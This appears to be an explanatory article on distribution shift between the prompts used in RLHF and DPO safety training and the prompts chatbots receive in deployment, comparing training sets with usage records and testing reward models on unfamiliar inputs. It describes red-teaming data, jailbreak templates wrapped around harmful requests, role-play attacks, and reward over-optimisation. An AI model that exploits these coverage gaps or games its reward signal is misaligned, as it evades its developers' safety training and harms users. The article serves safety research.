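# Distribution shift between training prompts and deployment prompts in RLHF safety training for chatbots

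## What does distribution shift mean for a chatbot trained on human feedback?

A chatbot is a language model that answers prompts. The prompt is everything the model is given before it writes an answer: the system instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's latest message. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its abilities. They then train it further to help with ordinary requests and decline dangerous ones. A central method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

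Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A chatbot learns safe behaviour from a limited set of prompts, but after release users can type whatever they like. Good behaviour on the training prompts is evidence of good behaviour after release, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the two sets of prompts differ.

### How RLHF works

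*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI first fine-tuned a pretrained model on answers that hired labellers had written. In reinforcement learning terms, the chatbot is a policy, written π(y | x), which gives a probability to each possible answer y to a prompt x. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

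Next the developer collects prompts, samples two or more answers to each from the reference policy, and asks a person to rank them. OpenAI's labellers, about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

The comparisons train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x, y). The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It puts the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible:

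$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here D is the set of comparisons, y_w is the answer the person preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and 𝔼 is the average over D. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower.

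This formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. So the loss never compares answers to different prompts, and it does not directly constrain scores for prompts outside D. Those scores depend on how the reward model generalises.

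In the last step the developer optimises the policy against the reward model, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO):

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D',\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

D′ is the set of prompts for this step, and y ~ π means that the policy being trained generates the answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far that policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the trained policy's own answers, and it equals zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities to answers. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

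The exact solution to this trade-off for a single prompt is to multiply each answer's reference probability by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy complies with a dangerous request 90% of the time and refuses 10%, and the reward model scores the refusal 2 points higher. The refusal rate rises to 45% with β = 1 and to 86% with β = 0.5. If the reward model scores both answers the same, the refusal rate stays at 10% for any β.

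### Three sets of prompts

Prompts enter this process when the developer trains the reward model, when the developer optimises the policy, and when the public uses the chatbot, and each stage has its own distribution of prompts. Published formulas often don't show this. Rafailov and colleagues use the same symbol, D, in the reward-model loss and the policy objective, which is harmless for their purposes, but laboratories don't have to use the same prompts for both. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts from customers and labellers for the reward model, and about 31,000 for policy optimisation, all from customers.

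"Training prompts" covers both the reward-model set and the policy set, and a type of prompt can be missing from either. If it is missing from the policy set, the reward model may score responses to it accurately, but the developer never optimises the policy on it. If it is missing from the reward-model set, the developer optimises the policy against scores that aren't based on human comparisons for that type of prompt. The second gap is probably more dangerous, because optimisation then pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

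Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend collecting conversations from a distribution close to deployment, with extra weight on examples that are hard for the reward model. They add that, in practice, the conversations developers gather are not guaranteed to match any particular distribution. They also note that a policy can perform badly in deployment even if every reward during training was correct, since deployment can always differ from training, and they class this problem as fundamental to RLHF.

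Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. The exact solution above gives the best policy in terms of the reward, so it can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy, as β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself, which the developer minimises directly on the human comparisons. DPO therefore has one set of training prompts instead of two, but the gap between that set and deployment remains. Unlike PPO, DPO cannot use extra prompts that nobody has labelled.

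In a small test, Rafailov and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and then gave them news articles. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, the figures were 36% and 26%. The drop doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift, because the reference summaries changed too. But the results give no sign that DPO suffered from not using the extra prompts PPO uses, or that either method avoids the problem. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) also treats both methods as vulnerable to a mismatch between preference data and deployment prompts, and notes that small changes in phrasing or notation can cause large drops in accuracy.

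### Prompt shift and response shift

Prompt shift is a difference between the distributions of training and deployment prompts. Response shift is a difference between the answers the reward model learned from and the answers it later scores. Much of the literature uses "distribution shift" for either. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) gives "overoptimization" as another name for distribution shift, though overoptimization mainly concerns answers.

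Training itself produces response shift, because the reward model learns from the reference policy's answers and optimisation then moves the policy towards different ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data. In over-optimisation, the score is a stand-in for what users want, and raising it past some point gives them less of what they want.

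Ackermann and colleagues show that when a reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, the best fit to the original policy's answers is generally not the best fit to the current policy's answers, even with unlimited comparisons from the original policy. They correct for this by weighting each old comparison by the probability that the current policy produces that pair of answers, divided by the probability that the original policy did. The prompt's probability cancels out of this ratio because they assume the distribution of prompts stays the same. If it changed, the weight would also have to be multiplied by the prompt's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in training, and the developer can only estimate the deployment frequency before release.

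The KL penalty doesn't prevent prompt shift either. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. But the developer computes it on training prompts, and nothing similar keeps users' prompts near those on which the reward model is accurate. A developer can detect response shift in the laboratory by sampling new answers and paying for new comparisons, but prompt shift appears when people start using the chatbot.

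In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, written when most such work concerned agents playing games, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued that a reward model should be accurate on states the agent has never visited, so that it can both draw the agent towards good outcomes it has not tried and steer it away from bad ones. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written of its answer. They considered distributional shift a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy, since further training can sometimes repair a policy as long as the reward model is intact. They knew of no principled solution, and suggested as fallbacks detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a human, or widening the training distribution until it covered all the relevant cases.

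### Coverage and the tail

Whether the training prompts are wide enough depends on coverage, meaning how far they include, with enough weight, the kinds of prompt met in deployment. Reinforcement learning theorists define coverage precisely, but for answers rather than prompts. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) say that the reference policy covers another policy if no answer is more than a fixed number of times as likely under that other policy as under the reference. They prove that DPO needs this to hold for every possible policy, while RLHF with fresh sampling needs it only for policies close to the reference. Both conditions apply only to prompts that have some probability under a single fixed distribution, so neither guarantees anything about a prompt outside it.

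The same kind of ratio can be calculated for prompts by dividing a prompt type's share of deployment by its share of training. A ratio of 1 means the type has its proper weight, a ratio of 20 means training underweights it by a factor of 20, and a type absent from training has no finite ratio. The term "out-of-distribution" covers both underweighted and absent types. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, apply the idea both to test examples far from the training set and to those in its low-density regions.

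Coverage is hardest in the tail, which consists of many types of prompt that are each rare. Suppose a developer draws 33,000 prompts at random from real traffic, the size of InstructGPT's reward-model set. A type that makes up 0.1% of traffic will appear about 33 times, but a type that makes up one prompt in 100,000 has a 72% chance of not appearing at all. If there are 5,000 such rare types, they account for 5% of traffic, and the collection will miss roughly 3,600 of them. This sampling problem arises even without prompt shift. Prompt shift adds to it when some of those types are more common in deployment than in the traffic the developer sampled.

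A chatbot can handle some kinds of prompts that its training data barely covers. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarise code, and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although such prompts were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Safety problems arise when a chatbot's abilities carry over to a new kind of prompt but its safety training does not, which is called mismatched generalization.

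### When the right answer changes

Prompt shift is a change in which prompts a chatbot receives. If the rule that determines the right answers stays the same, statisticians call this covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons, where a cartoon cat is still a cat. Concept shift is a change in the rule itself, so that the same prompt has a different right answer.

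InstructGPT is an example of concept shift. During training, OpenAI told its labellers to prioritise helpfulness when a user asked for something potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, it told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues explain. Even on identical prompts, a reward model that predicted the training labels perfectly would have been wrong by the evaluation's standard. Fixing this requires new labels, not just a wider range of prompts.

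Some apparent concept shift is really prompt shift. The same user message may need different answers in a children's homework app and a hospital's drug-reference tool, but the system instructions differ, so the prompts differ too. If the prompt lacks this context, it may be impossible to determine the right answer. OpenAI at first asked its labellers to rate whether outputs were potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

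Researchers disagree about whether changes in prompts or changes in preferences matter more. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that robust versions of DPO should guard mainly against uncertainty in the preferences, because prompts come from a well-understood and controllable collection process, while human preferences are noisy in a way that more data is unlikely to resolve. This describes the training set fairly but fits deployment poorly, since the developer does not control the collection process there. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) focus instead on changes in prompts, and seek models that keep their performance when prompts differ significantly from those used in fine-tuning.

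### Why one model has many failure rates

Sort all prompts into types. The overall failure rate is then a weighted average:

overall failure rate = sum over prompt types of (share of that type × failure rate on it)

The share of prompts of each type depends on who sends them, and the failure rate on each type depends on the model. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a change in the shares alone as sub-population shift.

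Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of familiar prompts and to 30% of prompts of one rare type. The rare type makes up 0.1% of training prompts and 2% of deployment prompts, which is a coverage ratio of 20.

| Source of prompts | Share of rare type | Failures from familiar prompts | Failures from rare type | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training collection | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.13% |
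| Ordinary users | 2% | 0.10% | 0.60% | 0.70% |
| An attacker who sends only the rare type | 100% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

The model is the same in every row. The failure rate rises more than fivefold from the first row to the second, and the rare type's share of all failures rises from under a quarter to about six in seven.

The training mix's weights also distort decisions about what to fix. Suppose the developer halves the failure rate on familiar prompts. The overall rate on the training mix falls from 0.13% to 0.08%, which looks like a large gain, but the rate for users falls only from 0.70% to 0.65%. Cutting the rare type's failure rate from 30% to 10% instead would lower the rate on the training mix only to 0.11%, but would lower the rate for users to 0.30%. The RLHF objective is also an average over training prompts, so it has the same bias.

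The identity is exact, but holding the failure rates fixed while the shares change is an assumption, and its accuracy depends on how prompts are sorted into types. If "medical questions" is a single type, and users ask about more unusual medicines than those in the training prompts, the failure rate within that type changes too. Narrower types help, but they leave fewer test prompts in each.

Any measured rate should be reported with the prompt distribution it was measured on. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed past conversations with an unreleased model in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They say their forecasts are conditional on the traffic they sampled. New applications, world events and the season can change what users send.

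The average rate of harmful answers over ordinary traffic doesn't measure the risk from an attacker, who can use only the worst type of prompt they can find and try it more than once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a harmful answer, five independent attempts produce at least one 83% of the time.

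## How do the prompts used in safety training differ from the prompts users send?

The companies that make the most widely used chatbots don't publish the prompts they currently train on or the prompts they receive, so outsiders have to compare one developer's training set with prompts sent to another product, often in a different year. The comparison is rough, but some of the differences are large.

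### Customers and crowdworkers

Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from real customers. Ouyang and colleagues took these from the Playground, a web page where customers try out models, and used none from the finished products that customers had built. They removed near-duplicates, capped each customer at 200 prompts and filtered out personal information. These steps are sensible, but they all make the collection less like raw traffic. The cap, for instance, reduces the share of prompts from the heaviest users. OpenAI also told labellers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, so ambiguous requests are probably rarer among the comparisons than in the Playground.

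Using customers' prompts helped. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. Both models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the one fine-tuned on labellers' answers, partly because of the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in public collections, made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Labellers sorted the prompts into ten categories, none of which was for dangerous requests.

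Anthropic deliberately collected prompts for safety training, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It paid crowdworkers to chat with its models in two ways. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for assistance and picked the better of two answers at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful answers, which is called red-teaming, and picked the worse of the two. This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-team comparisons. Of the red-team comparisons, 42,000 came from conversations with a weaker model that had not yet been through RLHF, and none came from the later models that Anthropic updated weekly.

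Anthropic optimised the policy on 137,000 prompts from these conversations and another 369,000 that a language model generated from about ten human-written examples at a time. Nearly three quarters of the prompts were therefore imitations of crowdworkers' prompts.

The crowdworkers were a narrow group. They lived in the United States, and early in the project about 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 of the attacks, written by 324 people, about 50 of whom wrote about 80%. Most of these workers earned a fixed sum per set of five conversations, and some responded by reusing one template with different words filled in. The released data contains no requests for malicious code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on Python code. It also contains no attacks that ask the model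 to role-play a malevolent character, which Anthropic's own staff found worked well.

### Recycled and model-written prompts

The leading laboratories have moved on from these 2022 collections, but later projects have kept reusing the prompts. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method that trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm, took most of its prompts from Anthropic's attacks and from a later collection called BeaverTails. *WildGuard* (2024), a tool that detects harmful prompts and answers, reused 9,491 prompts from Anthropic's data. WildGuard's training mix then became a source of training data for newer chatbots.

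Other developers have had language models write the prompts. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released 44,600 prompts in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, 77.6% of them written by two language models. The team listed 19 harm categories, from animal abuse to white-collar crime. For each category, they gave the model safety guidelines, example prompts and descriptions of three severity levels, and asked for one prompt at each level. They then had a model add context to prompts that were too terse. This method guarantees some coverage of each category but may miss requests that fit none of them.

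*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually complete prompt counts for a recent open recipe. The institute used 2.27 million prompts in supervised fine-tuning of its smaller reasoning model. About 90,000, or 4%, came from three safety collections, including WildGuard's, that the institute had already used in an earlier recipe. In the DPO stage, about 12,000 of 200,000 prompts, or 6%, were safety prompts. The final reinforcement learning stage had roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety.

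How much developers disclose about their training data in 2026 varies a lot. NVIDIA publicly released a collection of post-training datasets with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), along with the reward model it used for RLHF. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, reports that safety data made up about 0.22% of the tokens (word fragments) in supervised fine-tuning. That figure isn't comparable with Olmo 3's 4%, which is a share of prompts, because refusals are usually short and safety examples therefore probably contain fewer tokens than other examples. The Jais developers machine-translated a public NVIDIA safety set into Arabic and added harmful prompts written by native speakers. They also wrote variants of religious and regional prompts that the model had previously failed, and included harmless prompts as controls.

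### Records of real use

The most detailed figures on ChatGPT come from a 2025 study by OpenAI and academics at Duke and Harvard, who analysed over 1.5 million conversations. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that by mid-2025 ChatGPT was receiving 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users. At that rate, it took about one second to receive as many messages as there were prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model set, and 76 seconds to receive as many as there were in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

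OpenAI now updates the figures in *Signals individual data* (2026), which draws on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. The sample covers only personal accounts and excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

These studies give the share of conversations on each topic but not the conversations themselves. For those, researchers mostly use WildChat, whose creators offered people free access to ChatGPT models if they agreed to have their conversations recorded. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), the latest version covers April 2023 to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M, an older collection of about a million conversations, came from a public site where people try and compare models. *ShareChat* (2025) adds 142,808 conversations from five platforms.

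None of these is a random sample of users. Visitors to comparison sites are often there to test chatbots, and people who know they are being recorded may not ask their most private questions. Paying volunteers for their existing chat histories avoids some of this, because they wrote the messages before they knew researchers might read them. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses such histories, with more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people, but all of these people live in the United States and chose to take part.

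### Topic, language, length, wording and intent

The table compares documented training prompts with recorded use. The conversation lengths for real use come from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which counts a message and its answer as one exchange. The topic shares come from *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the 2025 study. The split between direct and disguised requests comes from *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), whose training pool still draws on PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails.

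| | Training prompts | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Anthropic's attacks: most often discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour and bullying | ChatGPT, July 2025: about 73% of messages unrelated to work; of these, 29% sought practical guidance and 24% information |
| Language | InstructGPT: over 96% English | ShareChat: 62% English, 18% Japanese, the rest spread over 93 languages |
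| Length | Anthropic's attacks: mostly 1 to 4 turns | WildChat: median 2 exchanges, mean 3.3; ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat: median 3, mean 7.5 |
| Wording | Safety Mid-Training: 75% of unsafe prompts are direct requests, 25% sit inside a jailbreak template | ChatGPT at work: most often writing, mainly changes to text the user supplies |
| Intent | Red-teaming is 27% of Anthropic's comparisons; unsafe prompts are 23% of the Safety Mid-Training pool | No reliable share of harmful requests |

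The topics differ because Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to make the AI "behave badly", and they chose offensive speech and violence. Workers with those instructions had little reason to ask whether two medicines are safe together, though that question can also get a dangerous answer. Self-harm was among the less common tags in the red-team data. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations were about relationships, feelings or personal reflection, which OpenAI's researchers called "fairly small". If the same share holds for messages, it comes to about 340 million messages a week.

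ShareChat's language figures don't represent any one product, and the Japanese share in particular may owe a lot to how the conversations were collected. Even so, there is a clear gap between these figures and the training data. Olmo 3's one multilingual source supplies 4% of its fine-tuning prompts and 2% of its DPO prompts, and it's a general collection, not a safety one. Developers often fill this gap with translations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes multilingual data built partly from machine translations of English examples. Translated prompts teach the model to handle English speakers' requests in another language, but they don't add the requests that only speakers of that language would make. The Jais developers' use of native writers suggests that they saw the same problem.

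Typical conversations in safety training and in deployment are fairly similar in length, but some user conversations are much longer. Half of WildChat's conversations have two exchanges or fewer, well within the range of Anthropic's attacks. But the mean lengths of user conversations are far above the medians. For Gemini conversations in ShareChat, the mean is 11.2 and the median is 3. Conversations with companion chatbots are much longer still. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports a mean of 564 turns for transcripts donated by users of the companion app Replika, although a few extremely long transcripts raise that mean and the researchers had removed transcripts that were too short.

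Counting conversations also understates how often a model receives a long prompt, because each new user message creates another prompt. Suppose nine conversations have two exchanges each and a tenth has 100. The long one is 10% of the conversations but contains 85% of the prompts. Researchers sometimes split a session into separate conversations when the subject changes, as *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* does for longer sessions. Splitting makes conversations look shorter, but a chatbot that receives the whole session still has the earlier subjects in its prompt.

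Training prompts tend to be tidily worded. Ganguli and colleagues asked workers to stick to one subject per attack and avoid obvious profanity, and a language model generated most of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts to imitate what a person with bad intentions would type. A user who pastes in a long document and asks for an edit sends a very different kind of prompt, in which any dangerous material may be in the middle of someone else's text.

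Intent is the only dimension on which training sets almost certainly overrepresent difficult prompts. It is hard to believe that a quarter of ChatGPT's messages are attempts to get something harmful, and developers have good reason to oversample such prompts, since a random sample of traffic would contain few of them. Outsiders can't calculate how large the difference is. OpenAI's Signals data classify messages by topic, by whether they concern work, and by whether the user is asking, doing or expressing something, but not by whether the request is harmful. WildChat includes the results of a moderation filter, so anyone can count flagged conversations. However, its users were people who wanted free access, and a filter for toxic language will flag crude fiction more readily than a polite request for help with fraud. A training set with many harmful prompts can still lack particular kinds,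 such as requests for malicious code in Anthropic's data.

### How to measure the gap

A developer can sort both sets of prompts into the same categories and divide each category's share of user prompts by its share of training prompts, which gives the coverage ratios described earlier. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that harm categories making up 14% of its training prompts made up 39% of its test prompts, a ratio of about 2.8. These ratios depend on how the categories are defined. When reviewers tagged a sample of Anthropic's attacks, "Other" was one of the common tags, and a developer can learn very little from a ratio for "Other". Published studies also use incompatible categories. For example, "generation" in InstructGPT's data does not mean the same thing as "writing" in OpenAI's later work.

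A classifier test avoids the need for categories. It works like this:

1. Take equal numbers of prompts from the two sets.
2. Convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style.
3. Train a simple classifier on some of the prompts to predict which set each came from.
4. Test it on the prompts it hasn't seen.

The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier rates a random prompt from the second set as more likely to belong to that set than a random prompt from the first. An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and 1.0 means that it separates them completely.

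Kumar and colleagues used a cleaned mixture of PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's data for training and three safety benchmarks for testing. Comparing two random halves of the training prompts gave an AUC of 0.503, close to the 0.5 expected when two sets don't differ. Comparing the training prompts with the benchmarks gave 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. A second embedding model gave almost the same results. The benchmark prompts therefore differ from the training prompts, at least in ways that an embedding captures.

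A classifier can have a high AUC even when the difference it detects doesn't matter. If one set consists of commands and the other of questions, a classifier may separate them perfectly while the chatbot treats both in the same way. A low AUC is only weak evidence that there is no important difference, because rare prompts barely affect the score. Suppose 99% of deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts and the other 1% are of a completely new kind. For ChatGPT in mid-2025, that 1% would have been 180 million messages a week. Even a perfect classifier can only separate the new prompts from the training prompts, so its AUC is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison of two halves of the same data, the score varied by about 0.014 from one round of testing to another, so a difference of 0.005 would be too small to detect.

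### Why the gap exists and why it moves

A lack of expertise explains more of the gap than a lack of money. Anthropic paid most of its red-teamers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so a million conversations at that rate would cost under $2 million. But Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their workers could judge whether an answer about weapons or drug chemistry was dangerous, and they suggested bringing in specialist organisations. Anthropic also tried recruiting workers internationally, but stopped after spot checks suggested that the quality was considerably lower. Stopping made the data cleaner and more American, though Bai and colleagues say they didn't study the difference in quality systematically.

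Privacy concerns also make training prompts less like the ones users send. Real traffic is the best source of realistic prompts, but it contains a lot of personal information, and OpenAI used only Playground prompts from customers it had notified. Filters for personal details are probably most likely to remove prompts from people describing their own medical, legal or family troubles, where a bad answer could do serious harm.

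Developers' choices about what to include also make training prompts differ from users' prompts. A team that works from a list of policy categories gets prompts that match the list, and people who write attacks by hand include only the ones they can think of. General clean-up has an effect too. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute filtered out or downsampled WildChat requests for images and excessive greetings, and removed examples with too many Chinese characters. The institute found that the topic filtering improved the model's behaviour, and image requests are of little use in training a text-only model, but users will still send them.

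If a developer matched its training prompts to what users send today, the two would differ again in a few months because usage keeps changing. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that messages about images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7% of ChatGPT use in a year, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image generation. Technical help fell from 12% to around 5%. Work messages fell from about half of the total in June 2024 to about 27% a year later, even though their number more than tripled, because personal messages grew about eightfold. In June 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* described people using the chatbot for a broader range of tasks and a user base that was becoming more global, both of which add to the long tail of uncommon prompts.

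Users also change their prompts as the model changes. People rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions because it was built to continue text, so OpenAI had to ask labellers to write the first instruction prompts. Once an early InstructGPT model was available, customers supplied such prompts themselves. Attackers adapt too, which is why *Safe RLHF* used new attacks, written against its latest model, in the second and third rounds of training.

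### Benchmarks are not deployment

Since production prompts are private, most outside research tests chatbots on safety benchmarks, which are also artificial collections of prompts. In the three benchmarks that Kumar and colleagues used, nearly all the prompts are harmful, and the mix of subjects depends on what the designers chose to include. Outsiders can't reweight a benchmark's harmful response rate to match real use, because they don't know how often users send each kind of prompt.

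A benchmark may also be too similar to the training data. *Safety Mid-Training* keeps evaluation examples out of its training data, but notes that both can come from the same family of datasets. Excluding the examples prevents the model from memorising the answers, but the test prompts can still share authors, categories and style with the training prompts. The score would then be a poor guide to how the model handles unfamiliar prompts.

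Anthropic first found that showing a model examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation made its answers to a fixed set of prompts much less toxic. Ganguli and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later found that the same method made almost no difference when crowdworkers attacked the models in live conversation. They suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than those from crowdworkers, who could see each answer and try again.

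## How well do reward models judge answers to unfamiliar prompts?

A reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons between answers, but developers use it to score answers to prompts outside that set. Researchers test it by comparing its scores with human choices on pairs of answers that weren't in its training data. To study unfamiliar inputs, they usually take existing pairs and change one thing that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as the language or the wording.

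Pair accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%.

Calibration is the match between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy. Its confidence in a choice is σ of the gap between the two scores, so a 2-point gap means 88% confidence. A well-calibrated reward model is right on 88% of the pairs where it has 88% confidence. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the pairs into bands by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the differences, giving more weight to bands with more pairs. A reward model that is 88% confident about every pair but right on only 70% has an error of 18 points. A low error doesn't guarantee a useful reward model, since one that is 60% confident about every pair and right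 on 60% has an error of zero.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

LeVine and colleagues set the early baseline by testing one small reward model on summaries of English texts. Each prompt was a text, and the two answers were competing summaries of it. They machine-translated the prompts and the answers separately into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

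| Prompt | Answers | Pair accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2 points, and translating the answers lowered it by 6.6. Calibration got worse only when the answers changed. On this evidence, response shift harms reward model performance more than prompt shift does.

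Part of the reason may be that both answers in a pair share a prompt, so if a strange prompt raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, pair accuracy doesn't change. The prompt also matters less for summaries, because a reader can often pick the better-written summary without seeing the original. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. A reward model whose scores depend little on the prompt will look robust to prompt shift, but that isn't good for safety, because the same list of maximum doses can be a good answer to a nurse and a dangerous one to a user in crisis.

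The choice of languages also limits how far the result generalizes. French, Spanish and German are close to English and common in pretraining data, and LeVine and colleagues suspect that multilingual pretraining made the translations fairly familiar to the reward model. I would therefore read the 2-point loss as a result about summaries in well-known European languages, not as an estimate for rare or dangerous requests.

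They also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone, using the energy score, −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. It is high when both scores are low, which they took as a sign that the input doesn't resemble the training data. The AUROC (the AUC described earlier) was 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated answers and 77% for both together, where 50% is chance. With a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, the detector misclassified 71.5% of the other group when only the prompts were translated.

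The energy score is too weak a signal to tell a developer which prompts to distrust. The training loss may explain why. Adding 5 points to both answers' scores leaves the loss unchanged but lowers the energy score by 5, so the detector depends on the absolute level of the scores, which training doesn't determine. Two bad answers to a familiar prompt can also get low scores.

A much larger test also found that changes to answers do more harm than changes to prompts. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined 26 reward models under ten kinds of change, five to prompts and five to answers. They measured how much each model's confidence in the preferred answer fell, which can reveal a problem before the model starts to prefer the other answer. For each kind of change, they divided the average fall by its standard deviation and tested whether chance could explain it. On general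 chat, translating the answers caused a statistically significant fall in 22 of the 26 models, while typing errors in the prompts caused one in 11.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the changes to prompts were minor (extra quotation marks, odd spacing, a stray username or web link, and typing errors), while translating an answer changes nearly every word. The study shows that reward models handle untidy prompts better than restyled answers, but it doesn't show how well they handle prompts of a very different kind.

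Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) include some prompts of that kind in *reWordBench*. They took the dangerous requests from RewardBench, a popular benchmark of 2,985 test pairs, and placed them inside four well-known jailbreak templates. They kept the two answers, a refusal and a harmful reply, the same, so any change in a reward model's accuracy came from the prompt.

| Reward model | Accuracy on plain requests | Range over the four templates |
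|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 91% | 89% to 96% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91% | 87% to 95% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 89% | 39% to 58% |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 87% | 32% to 88% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B | 91% | 8% to 67% |

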